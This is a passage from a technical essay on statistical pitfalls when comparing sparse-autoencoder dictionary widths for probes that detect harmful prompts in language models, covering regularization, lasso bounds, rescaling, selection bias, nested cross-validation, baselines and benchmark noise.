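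According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the publicly released Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 use a Matryoshka loss. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 don't. A wide dictionary could therefore hurt a probe on Gemma 2 but not the same probe on Gemma 3, even if both language models represented harmful requests in the same way.

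## How regularization interacts with width

When a broad latent splits into 20 narrow ones, a ridge penalty that barely shrinks the probe's weight on the broad latent can shrink its weight on each narrow one by two-thirds. The measured effect of width therefore depends partly on the type and strength of the penalty.

### Four ways to restrain a probe

Ridge shrinks every weight without setting any to exactly zero, which suits a signal spread over many latents. Lasso suits a signal carried by a few. Take a latent with a true weight of 1 that fires with value 1 on $n_j$ harmful prompts and on nothing else. With half the summed squared error as the loss, lasso minimizes

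$$\tfrac12 n_j(1-w)^2+\lambda|w|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{n_j}\right).$$

Suppose there are 500 harmful prompts and $\lambda=20$. One broad latent keeps 96% of its weight, while each of 20 non-overlapping splits keeps 20%. At $\lambda=25$, the broad latent still keeps 95%, but all 20 splits drop to zero and a probe that uses them detects nothing.

The elastic net combines the two penalties:

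$$\lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\right].$$

In the elastic net penalty, $\alpha$ sets the mix of ridge and lasso, from 0 (ridge only) to 1 (lasso only). The main advantage of elastic net is with duplicated latents, because the ridge part makes sharing the weight equally among them the only solution, while lasso alone has many solutions. It helps little with split latents, which fire on different prompts and so can't share a weight.

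Top-k selection regularizes the probe by limiting the number of weights. If the $k$ columns were chosen without looking at the labels, the least-squares variance formula would give a noise error, with 1,000 labels, of about 0.016 times the noise variance at $k=16$ and 0.15 times at $k=128$, whatever the dictionary width. In practice, the columns are chosen using the labels, and the mean-difference ranking that Kantamneni and colleagues use scores each latent on its own. A latent for news reports that is useful only for cancelling false alarms from a weapons latent could therefore rank last.

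The ranking also disadvantages splits. The broad latent in the example has a mean difference of 1, and each of the 20 splits has a difference of 0.05. A latent for a demanding tone that fires on 60% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones has a difference of 0.10, so it would rank below the broad latent but above every split.

| | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Many relevant latents | Few relevant latents | Few groups of similar latents | Latents that each separate the classes |
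| Rare latents | Small weight | Often zero | Small or zero | Low rank |
| Exact copies | Equal weights | Any division of the weight | Equal weights | Several of the $k$ places |
| Splits | Each one shrinks | All can drop out together | Much like lasso if $\alpha$ is near 1 | Each ranks lower than the broad latent |
| Best strength in a wider dictionary | Can rise 64-fold or fall toward zero | Rises slightly | Much like lasso if $\alpha$ is near 1 | Larger $k$ if relevant latents split |

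The entries on rare latents assume the researcher has not rescaled the columns. The ridge entry for the best penalty strength is based on two cases from regression theory: independent columns that add no new signal, and columns that all measure the same few hidden variables.

### What lasso pays for width

Lasso has an error bound that separates the cost of more candidate latents from the cost of more relevant ones. Let $s$ be the number of latents with nonzero true weights, and let $\tau^2$ be the noise variance, which the earlier formulas wrote as $s^2$. Suppose every column has a mean square of 1 and the noise is Gaussian. Lasso minimizes

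$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Xw\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

An irrelevant latent can enter the probe when its column happens to line up with the noise. The dot product of one column with the noise has standard deviation $\tau\sqrt n$, and the largest of $p$ such products is about $\tau\sqrt{2n\log p}$. The standard proof sets $\lambda$ to twice that value. Write $\Delta$ for the error in the fitted weights. The fitted weights can't have a higher loss than the true ones, and a few lines of algebra turn this into two facts:

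$$\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2\le 3\lambda\sum_{j\ \text{relevant}}|\Delta_j|, \qquad \sum_{j\ \text{irrelevant}}|\Delta_j|\le 3\sum_{j\ \text{relevant}}|\Delta_j|.$$

The remaining step needs a condition on the columns. For every $\Delta$ that satisfies the second inequality, the training predictions must change by a minimum amount, $\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2/n\ge\kappa\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$, with $\kappa$ above zero. Statisticians call this the restricted eigenvalue condition. Combining it with the first inequality gives

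$$\frac{\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2}{n}\le \frac{72\,\tau^2}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{s\log p}{n}.$$

The 72 is very loose, so the bound is useful for its rate, $s\log(p)/n$, and not for its absolute value. With the 1,000 labels of the running example, the rate takes these values:

| Width $p$ | Relevant latents $s$ | $s\log(p)/n$ | Compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 5 | 0.069 | 1.43 |
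| 16,384 | 40 | 0.39 | 8 |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 0.55 | 11.4 |

Going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents raises $\log_2 p$ from 14 to 20, a factor of only 1.43. If each of five relevant latents splits into eight, $s$ rises from 5 to 40, which alone raises the rate eightfold. Splitting can therefore raise the rate far more than the extra candidates do. If the wide dictionary keeps the five broad latents alongside the narrow ones, a probe can still use just those five, and the rate rises only by a factor of 1.43.

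Even 1.43 is probably too high for a probe that reads one token, because only active latents count toward $p$. If the wide dictionary has about three times as many active latents, as in the earlier rough estimate, the logarithm rises by only 12%. With max pooling, the factor could be close to 1.43.

The bound also requires noise with thin tails and few enough relevant latents that $s\log p$ is well below $n$. A ratio of 0.55 is already uncomfortably high. The bound covers only predictions on the training prompts, and extending it to new prompts requires the latents to behave similarly there. If a relevant latent never fires in training, changing its weight has no effect on the training predictions, so $\kappa$ is zero and there is no guarantee. Logistic regression has similar bounds, with further conditions on how close the true probabilities come to 0 and 1.

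### When latents are correlated

An exact copy of a relevant latent also makes $\kappa$ zero. Moving weight from one copy to the other doesn't change the predictions, so the labels can't determine the individual weights. A near-copy leaves $\kappa$ positive but small, which can make the bound too large to be useful.

A weaker bound survives any correlation:

$$\frac{\lVert X\Delta\rVert_2^2}{n}\le 6\tau\sqrt{\frac{2\log p}{n}}\;\lVert w^*\rVert_1.$$

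Under this bound, four times as many labels only halve the error, while under the faster rate they cut it to a quarter. Lasso on correlated latents can still predict well on prompts like the training ones, but it may select the wrong latents.

Suppose 500 prompts mention weapons, split equally among 20 subtypes, five of them harmful. The dictionary has a broad weapons latent and a narrow latent for each subtype, and each latent has value 1 when it fires. The best probe uses only the narrow latents for the five harmful subtypes. Lasso can't select exactly those five latents at any penalty $\lambda$. If it used only them, it would shrink each weight by $\lambda/25$, leaving an error of $\lambda/25$ on each of the 125 harmful prompts. The broad latent fires on all of these prompts, so its dot product with the errors would be $5\lambda$. Lasso leaves out a latent only if that product is at most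 $\lambda$, so the broad latent gets some weight. At $\lambda=10$, harmful weapons prompts score 0.60 and harmless ones score 0.11. If the researcher first scales all columns to the same length, the product falls to $1.12\lambda$, which is still too large. With four harmful subtypes it would be $0.89\lambda$, and lasso could select the right latents.

Real dictionaries contain groups of overlapping latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models in which one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance. A typical SAE rebuilt that direction from 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, about 1% of its working latents. At most 2.6% of them had a match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan did not train probes, but a sparse probe that needs this direction would have to choose among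 overlapping latents, and its choice would be of little use in predicting which latents a probe would choose in another dictionary of the same width.

### Rescaling the latents

The penalty on a latent's weight depends on the latent's scale. Dividing a latent by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$ changes the ridge penalty on its original weight $w_j$ to $\lambda\sigma_j^2w_j^2$ and the lasso penalty to $\lambda\sigma_j|w_j|$. Rare latents have small standard deviations, so rescaling cuts their penalty the most.

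Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work this out for binary features with uncorrelated columns. A feature that equals 1 on a fraction $q$ of examples has variance $v=q(1-q)$. Without label noise, a ridge probe keeps $nv/(nv+\lambda)$ of the true weight on the original feature and $n/(n+\lambda)$ on one with unit variance. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=50$, the formulas give these shares:

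| Latent fires on | Weight kept, original units | Weight kept, unit variance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts | 83% | 95% |
| 10 prompts | 17% | 95% |
| 1 prompt | 2% | 95% |

Rescaling multiplies the weight of the latent that fires once by nearly 50, compared with 1.14 for the latent that fires on half the prompts. This helps if the rare latent is a real sign of harm, but it also lets one wrong label determine the weight almost by itself. A wide dictionary has many more rare latents, so rescaling affects it more.

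Ridge treats all binary features alike after division by the standard deviation. Lasso needs division by the variance to do the same, which favours rare features even more. Larsson and Wallin's formula for the chance that lasso selects a feature can be used to measure this drawback. In one example, there are 1,000 prompts, the noise variance is 1, and a latent fires on ten prompts. For each scaling, $\lambda$ is set so that lasso has a 0.3% chance of selecting an irrelevant latent that fires on half the prompts.

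| Each latent divided by | Selected if true weight is 1 | Selected if irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | almost never | almost never |
| Standard deviation | 56% | 0.3% |
| Variance | 99% | 55% |

Scaling the features can't fully remove the effect of rarity on the elastic net, because its L1 and L2 penalties need different corrections. Larsson and Wallin instead give each feature its own penalty, proportional to its variance, which removes this effect when there is no noise.

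Larsson and Wallin also ran simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 binary features, 20 of them relevant. Without feature scaling, lasso always gave a weight of zero to the most unbalanced relevant feature, which took its less common value on 1% of examples. Correlation between the features did not appear to change this. The best scaling differed across three real datasets, and on one of them the error was very sensitive to the choice of scaling. They suggest tuning the scaling along with the penalty. The best scaling for SAE latents could also differ between dictionary widths, because firing rates vary with width.

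### Refitting after selection

Lasso's penalty, $\lambda$, has to be large enough to exclude thousands of irrelevant latents, but it then applies the same shrinkage to the coefficients of the relevant ones. Researchers can avoid this by using lasso only to choose latents and then fitting a new probe on those latents with no penalty.

Refitting without the penalty can reduce error substantially if lasso selected the right latents. With uncorrelated columns of unit variance and $\lambda=\tau\sqrt{2n\log p}$, lasso shrinks each large weight by $0.17\tau$ in a million-latent dictionary with 1,000 labels. For 40 relevant latents, this adds about $1.1\tau^2$ of error, while an unpenalized fit on the correct 40 has a noise error of only about $0.04\tau^2$. If lasso also selected latents that match the labels by chance, refitting increases the error from them, because a latent that barely passed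 the threshold had a weight near zero and the refit restores it to full size. Refitting also can't recover a split latent that lasso dropped.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on harmful intent, using 4,046 training prompts and SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They either chose $k$ latents by mean difference or varied the lasso penalty until about $k$ latents remained, then refit without a penalty. The two methods gave similar results for $k$ between 2 and 50.

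This is only weak evidence that the selection method doesn't matter. The task was easy in distribution, where probes with a moderate $k$ were nearly perfect, so the methods had little room to differ. Smith and colleagues had four times as many labels as the running example and did not report a comparison across widths. On such an easy task, the selected latents may also separate the training classes completely, in which case the refitted weights depend on when the software stops fitting.

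### Fitting a selection or the whole dictionary

Kantamneni and colleagues' probes combine two of the methods, top-k selection and then lasso. The first step reduces as many as a million columns to 128 or fewer, which leaves far fewer for the lasso to exclude, but the lasso can't restore any that the ranking missed.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, also use far less than the whole dictionary. They tested an SAE with 16,384 latents on four text-classification datasets, using Gemma 3 4B. Average accuracy rose from 0.891 with one latent to 0.949 with 20, then fell to 0.944 with 50. They stopped there because they consider fitting the whole dictionary at such widths "degenerate". They give no measurement to support this, and the drop of 0.005 is too small to establish it.

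An unpenalized probe has no unique solution when it has more varying feature columns than training examples. Adding a ridge or elastic-net penalty gives it a single solution, so width alone does not cause the problem.

Mei and Ma successfully fit whole dictionaries with an elastic net in their safety study. They first divided each latent by its root mean square on the 1,200 training prompts, then minimized

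$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot\tilde z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\left[0.9\lVert w\rVert_1+\frac{0.1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\tilde z_i$ holds the rescaled latents and $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They chose $\lambda$ by AUC on 300 validation prompts. If several values came within 0.002 of the best, they took the one with the fewest nonzero weights.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
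|---|---|---|
| Width | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Chosen $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Nonzero weights | 415 | 862 |
| Test AUC | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Missed harmful prompts | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| False alarms | 7.3% | 6.0% |

The probe on the narrower dictionary has more nonzero weights, but its penalty is also ten times weaker and it uses a different language model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width. The table does show that a probe on a whole dictionary can work with 1,200 labels.

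The weight counts are also not a reliable measure of how many latents are relevant. If the labels were random, the latent most correlated with them out of 65,536 independent latents would enter an empty probe at any lasso penalty below about 0.07. The lasso part of the chosen penalty was 0.009 for Gemma and 0.0009 for Llama, so many of the selected latents could be chance matches. Tuning for prediction often leads to such weak penalties, because a few extra latents with small weights hurt predictions less than heavily shrinking the weights of the useful ones.

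Mei and Ma's rescaling adds to this risk. A latent that fires on one of the 1,200 prompts has a rescaled value of about 35, compared with about 1.4 for a latent that fires at a steady strength on half of them. Mei and Ma set no minimum number of firings. The tie-break for sparser probes also has a narrow margin of 0.002. The 95% interval for Gemma's test AUC runs from 0.914 to 0.963, so a difference that small on a validation set of the same size is well within the noise.

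### Choosing the strength at each width

Comparing widths at one fixed penalty can favour either dictionary. In the lasso example, $\lambda=25$ leaves the broad latent with 95% of its weight and removes all the splits, so the wide dictionary looks useless. At $\lambda=1$, the splits keep 96% of their weight. A penalty that suits the narrow dictionary can also be too weak for the wide one. With independent columns, a threshold of $\tau\sqrt{2n\log p}$ set for 16,384 latents lets in an irrelevant latent about once in six datasets, but the same threshold applied to a million active latents lets in about 11 per dataset.

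A fair comparison therefore tunes the penalty separately for each width, over a range wide enough that the best value isn't at either end. Kantamneni and colleagues tune it for each probe, choosing among ten values by validation AUC. Those values span ten orders of magnitude, so neighbouring ones differ by a factor of about 13. In the running example, the larger number of candidate latents would by itself raise the lasso penalty by only 20% between the two widths, which is far less than one step. Splitting can require lowering the penalty by much more than that, and a coarse grid could include the best value for one width but miss it for the other. Top-k probes also need $k$ tuned for each width, because a fixed $k$ of 16 is more than enough when five latents matter but too few when 40 do.

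Tuning also has limits when the validation prompts resemble the training prompts. For example, suppose a ridge probe has 1,000 labels, noise variance 1 and uncorrelated latents. A hundred common latents each have variance 0.25 and a true weight of 0.1. One rare latent fires on about 1% of prompts and has a true weight of 1. In the shifted data, it fires on 20% of prompts and nothing else changes.

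| Ridge penalty | Error on familiar data | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.237 |

Validation on familiar data selects a penalty near 100, because the common latents are noisy and account for most of the error. The best penalty for the shifted data is close to 1, and using 100 doubles the error. The rare latent was always useful, but it fired too rarely for keeping its weight to reduce the validation error much. Splitting produces many latents of this kind, so choosing the penalty this way might increase error more for a wide dictionary.

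The chosen penalty can also be too weak. In an early version of their data, Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Validating on data from the same sources would favor penalties weak enough to keep this latent, even though it has nothing to do with harm. They found the problem by inspecting the latents, then cleaned the data.

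For their out-of-distribution tests, Kantamneni and colleagues stop using validation scores to choose between methods, because the validation data no longer represent the test data. They still train the probes under standard conditions. Mei and Ma likewise tune only on unaltered prompts. A researcher who expects a shift can instead set aside some sources or prompt formats for tuning and test on others. This may not find the right regularization penalty for an unfamiliar attack, but it gives lower scores to probes that work only on the format of the training data.

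## Selection bias in choosing latents, dictionaries and baselines

The question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues found separated harmful from harmless prompts because of a flaw in their dataset. In a dictionary of a million latents, other latents will separate the two classes by luck. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so it overstates how well the winner will do on new prompts. This selection bias, or winner's curse, can distort a comparison of widths when a researcher chooses latents within a dictionary, a dictionary from many widths and sparsities, or the baseline to report against.

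### The luckiest latent in a dictionary

Suppose a latent has nothing to do with harm. Its true AUC is 0.5, but its AUC on a small set of labelled prompts will be somewhat higher or lower. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative prompts and no tied values, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives an approximately normal distribution around 0.5 with standard deviation

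$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}.$$

This is 0.058 for 50 prompts of each class and 0.018 for 500 of each. The expected maximum of $p$ independent standard normal variables, which *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) uses in a proof about random walks, is about

$$m_p = \sqrt{2\log p} - \frac{\log\log p + \log 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\log p}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

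It equals 3.99 for 16,384 variables and 4.89 for 1,048,576. The best of $p$ useless latents therefore has an expected AUC of about $0.5 + m_p\sigma$:

| Labelled prompts | Best of 16,384 | Best of 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 500 positive, 500 negative | 0.57 | 0.59 |

With 100 labels, a real latent with a true AUC of 0.70 would usually score below the best of a million useless ones. The wide dictionary's top AUC would also be about 0.05 higher than the narrow one's, even with no better latents in it. With the 1,000 labels of the running example, that gap shrinks to less than 0.02. Adding labels helps much more than narrowing the dictionary. Ten times as many labels cut the best useless latent's excess over an AUC of 0.5 by about two-thirds, while a dictionary 64 times narrower cuts it by less than a fifth.

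Both assumptions behind the table, independent latents and no ties, exaggerate the effect. Correlated latents tend to score well by luck at the same time, so they offer fewer separate chances of a high score. *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* cites Slepian's lemma, which implies that lower correlations give a larger expected maximum for normal variables with fixed variances. In an extreme case, if a million latents consisted of 16,384 groups of 64 identical copies, the expected best score with 100 labels would be 0.73, as in the narrow dictionary.

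Rare firing makes an even bigger difference. If a latent fires on $a$ of the 50 positive prompts and on no negative ones, all the other prompts tie at zero and its AUC is

$$0.5 + \frac{a}{100}.$$

To reach an AUC of 0.73, the latent has to fire on 23 positive prompts. Under the earlier rough model, in which all latents fire equally often and the probe reads one token per prompt, the best narrow latent would probably fire by chance on three positive prompts and no negative ones, for an AUC of 0.53. The best wide latent would fire on two, for an AUC of 0.52, so the narrow dictionary now has a slight advantage. Real dictionaries fall in between, because they contain some latents that fire very often. If 200 useless latents each fired on half of the prompts, the best of them would have an expected AUC of about 0.65 at either width.

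A probe on many latents can still fit noise, since small coincidences add up. In the equal-firing model, about 2,500 latents in the wide dictionary fire on exactly one positive prompt and no other prompt. Together, 128 of these latents chosen at random would fire on about 46 of the 50 positive prompts, giving a probe a training AUC of 0.96 on meaningless labels. A probe on the narrow dictionary would fit these labels at least as closely, because that dictionary has more latents that fire on two or three positive prompts.

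Testing a latent on new prompts from the same source can show whether its score was due to luck, but not whether the data are flawed. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent among the top 128 for each of their datasets. The best latent for headlines from the Obama presidency had a test AUC of 0.78, but its automatically written description was about strings of numbers. Luck can't explain that score, because even on 100 test prompts, the smallest test set they allow, the best of 128 useless latents would have an expected AUC of about 0.65. Either the description is poor or the latent responds to something that differs between the two sets of headlines, and more test prompts of the same kind wouldn't show which.

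### Choosing latents inside the validation loop

Cross-validation estimates how a probe will do on new prompts by holding out one part of the data at a time, training the probe on the rest and testing it on the held-out part. A common mistake is to rank the latents once on all the labelled prompts and then cross-validate only the probe's weights, because the held-out labels have already influenced which latents the probe uses.

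With 100 random labels and independent latents, a researcher who made this mistake with a one-latent probe would report an AUC of about 0.73 for the narrow dictionary and 0.78 for the wide one, but both probes would score 0.5 on new prompts. *Molecular signatures from omics data* covers a field that also has far more features than samples, and it warns that this kind of cross-validation can give perfect scores on randomly assigned labels.

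Ranking the latents separately in each fold removes this leak, but tuning can cause another. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated 6,000 gene measurements for 40 samples, 20 from each class, with no real difference between the classes. For a support vector machine, they held out one sample at a time and picked the three best features using only the other 39. They tried many settings of two tuning parameters and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error was below 30% in 38% of the simulated datasets, although the true error was 50%. For a second classifier, with one tuning parameter, the lowest cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets.

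More labels would reduce the bias. An error rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points when measured on 40 samples, and 1.6 points on 1,000. But a safety team with a few dozen examples of a rare attack has about as little data as Varma and Simon used.

Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which puts every choice that uses labels inside an inner loop and keeps an outer loop for scoring. For an SAE probe with 1,000 labels, it could work like this:

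1. Split the prompts into five outer folds of 200, and keep near-duplicates in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside and split the other 800 prompts into five inner folds.
3. For each candidate $k$ and penalty, rank the latents and fit the probe on four inner folds, then score it on the fifth. Repeat for every inner fold and average the scores.
4. Take the settings with the best average, repeat the ranking and fitting on all 800 prompts, and score the result once on the outer fold.
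5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and average the five outer scores.

A researcher can compare widths by running the whole procedure once per dictionary on the same outer folds. To estimate the performance of "try every width and keep the best", the researcher can add width as a setting in step 3. The SAE can stay outside both loops because its training used no labels. A rule such as "keep latents that fire on at least ten harmful prompts" uses labels, so it belongs inside the loops.

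Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate came very close to the error on independent data, whether or not the classes really differed. However, the estimate measures the average result of the whole procedure rather than the performance of any single probe, because the five outer folds may select different latents and even different values of $k$.

### The best of many dictionaries

The same bias applies when a researcher compares whole dictionaries, although there are far fewer candidates, perhaps a few dozen instead of a million. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves this. If each of $N$ independent scores has probability $F(x)$ of being at most $x$, the probability that the best score is at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller than $F(x)$ whenever $F(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The best score therefore has a higher expected value than a typical one, as long as the scores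 vary.

The size of the overstatement depends on whether the candidates share test prompts. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove the exact worst cases. Let $V$ be the sum of the noise variances of $M$ scores. The best score can overstate the best true value by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2M}}\,\sqrt V \ \text{ (independent noise)}, \qquad \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sqrt V \ \text{ (no negative correlations)}.$$

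The second constant is larger, but for a fixed number of test prompts, sharing them still gives a lower worst-case bias because it makes $V$ smaller. With 64 prompts and eight candidates, sharing lets us score each candidate on all 64, while splitting the prompts leaves only eight per candidate and makes $V$ eight times as large. Splitting them therefore makes the worst-case bias 2.1 times as high.

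In practice the gap is wider, because an unusually hard set of shared items lowers every score without changing the ranking. Viakhirev and colleagues compared configurations of a language model, and separately a range of small classifiers, in 448 simulated selection problems. The median overstatement was 4.9 times smaller with shared items than with separate ones. In one case, with eight configurations and a budget of 64 exam questions, the winner's accuracy was overstated by 3.1 percentage points with shared questions and 18.9 points with separate ones. In the shared design, the selected configuration was on average only 0.4 points worse than the true best, so a winner can be a good choice even when its reported score is too high.

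Suppose a researcher trains SAE probes using four sparsities at each of Gemma Scope's seven widths, and all 28 dictionaries give probes with a true AUC of 0.90. On 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, each measured AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.023. If the dictionaries share the prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an assumption), the highest measured AUC will be about 0.92. If each dictionary had separate prompts, it would be about 0.945. In both cases, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the width with the highest AUC improved the probe.

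*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes a correction that shrinks as the gap between the winner and the other candidates grows. Dictionary widths tend to have similar scores, so the correction usually shrinks little when choosing among them.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues deal with this bias through a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner has a set of probing methods, the quiver. For each dataset, the rule picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data and reports that method's AUC on separate test data. The value of SAE probes is the change in test AUC when they join the quiver:

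$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines}).$$

Under this rule the gain can be negative. If they had reported the highest test AUC in each quiver, adding methods could never have lowered the result, and even useless probes would sometimes have appeared to help. The study's two first authors, writing as Subhash and Josh, describe this happening to them in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they took the maximum over test AUCs. After they switched to choosing by validation AUC, they could no longer reliably tell which method was better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

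The baselines were five methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The SAE probes used three widths (16k, 131k and 1M) and two values of $k$. With about 1,000 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were added to the methods to choose from. On the other 99 datasets, test AUC did not change, because the same baseline was chosen with or without SAE probes. The average change over all 113 datasets is therefore about one-eighth of the average change on the 14 where an SAE probe was chosen.

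Kantamneni and colleagues used test AUC to decide which SAEs and values of $k$ to keep, which they acknowledge is a slight leakage of test data. The effect is probably small, since they relied on trends across many datasets and kept three widths instead of only the best one. The leakage would also favour the SAE probes, so it can't explain why those probes performed poorly.

The other weakness works against SAEs, because each extra SAE probe is another chance for a method to score well on validation by luck and then score worse on the test set. The validation sets were small enough for this to matter, with about 205 of the 1,024 examples in the usual split. Kantamneni and colleagues checked for this by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the baseline on test AUC, and the SAE probes still did worse.

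Counting how often the quiver picks each width can also be misleading. With very few training examples, most methods have a perfect validation AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues break these ties in favour of SAE probes, and then the smallest width among them, so a high count for the 16k dictionary in that setting would mostly reflect the tie-break.

### The choice of baseline

A fair validation rule does not correct for a weak baseline. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment on bioweapons prompts, SAE probes slightly outperformed dense probes. The SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, and the dense probes used the maximum of each entry in the activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that taking the maximum makes little sense for dense probes, because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. They found that dense probes built this way did poorly.

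They then measured how much the baseline matters on a random sample of their datasets, with $k=128$:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, by validation | Last token or attention-pooled, by validation | 8.7% |

The attention-pooled baseline learns two directions, $q$ and $v$. With $a_t$ for the activation at token $t$, its score is

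$$\sum_t \frac{e^{a_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{a_u\cdot q}}\,(a_t\cdot v),$$

so $q$ determines how much each token counts and $v$ reads the concept from it. Pooling raised the SAE win rate about ninefold, and giving the baseline access to the same tokens removed more than half of the wins. Most of the apparent benefit of SAE latents in the middle row was a benefit of reading the whole prompt.

These win rates come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues say they sampled 60, but the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, and none of them matches a whole number of wins out of 60. If 46 is right, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets. A win rate also counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1.

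Baselines can get an unfair advantage too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because the baselines did best there. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that some concepts may have a clean direction only at another layer. A dense probe can make up for this by combining many weak signals, which a probe on a few latents can't do. Someone replied, accepting the point in principle but doubting that it would make a big difference.

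In a comparison of widths, the baseline is the other dictionary, which needs the same pooling and equally careful tuning. A random dictionary is another useful control. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) replaced a 16k SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the same L0. Probes on five latents from the random SAE averaged 0.744 accuracy on three datasets, compared with 0.858 for the real SAE. Much of a sparse probe's accuracy above 0.5 can therefore come from choosing among many arbitrary directions. A random dictionary at each width would show how much of any improvement comes from having more directions to choose from.

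### How noisy the benchmarks are

Chanin mainly examines SAEBench, the benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues. He ran its tests five times on the same SAE, a 65k dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise in the benchmark.

If $s$ is the standard deviation across those five runs, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt2$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, Chanin uses a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two SAEs with one run each then have to differ by

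$$2.78 \times s\sqrt2 \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. He also tested a 16k dictionary from the same layer, so his results allow a small comparison of widths. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| Benchmark | 16k | 65k | Smallest reliable difference, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on 113 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probes on 113 datasets, $k=5$ | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
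| Probes on 5 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probes on 5 datasets, $k=5$ | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Predicting a latent's firing from its description | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a probe (10 latents) | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |

The 113 datasets come from Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin rates this version of probing as the most reliable benchmark he tested. The two widths tie on it with one latent, and the narrow dictionary leads by 0.006 with five, a difference too small for single runs to establish. The narrow dictionary has a larger lead in the five-dataset version, but the wide dictionary does better on descriptions. Choosing which row to report could therefore favour either width.

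The last row deserves little weight because a perfect artificial dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on that benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal. Chanin recommends against using it or a related benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation, whose scores often fell as SAE training continued.

Averaging several runs makes smaller differences detectable. Chanin states a threshold of roughly $1.6s$ for three runs per SAE and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. By the formula, the narrow dictionary's lead of 0.006 is larger than the benchmark's noise when each score is an average of five runs.

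Training the SAE also adds noise, which rerunning the evaluation does not measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. All had 32,768 latents and differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. On 9 of 34 scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. One of the nine was the score for the 113-dataset probe with $k=16$, a setting that Kantamneni and colleagues use throughout.

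If the winners were random, about 13 of the 34 scores would have three different winners, and Chanin notes that the nine observed are not beyond chance. Another nine scores had the same winner every time, compared with about two expected by chance. Most of these consistent scores measure reconstruction or related basic properties, but they include the 113-dataset probe with $k=5$. The benchmarks can therefore detect some small differences between SAEs, but one training run per variant often isn't enough to find the better one.

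### What a single comparison of widths can support

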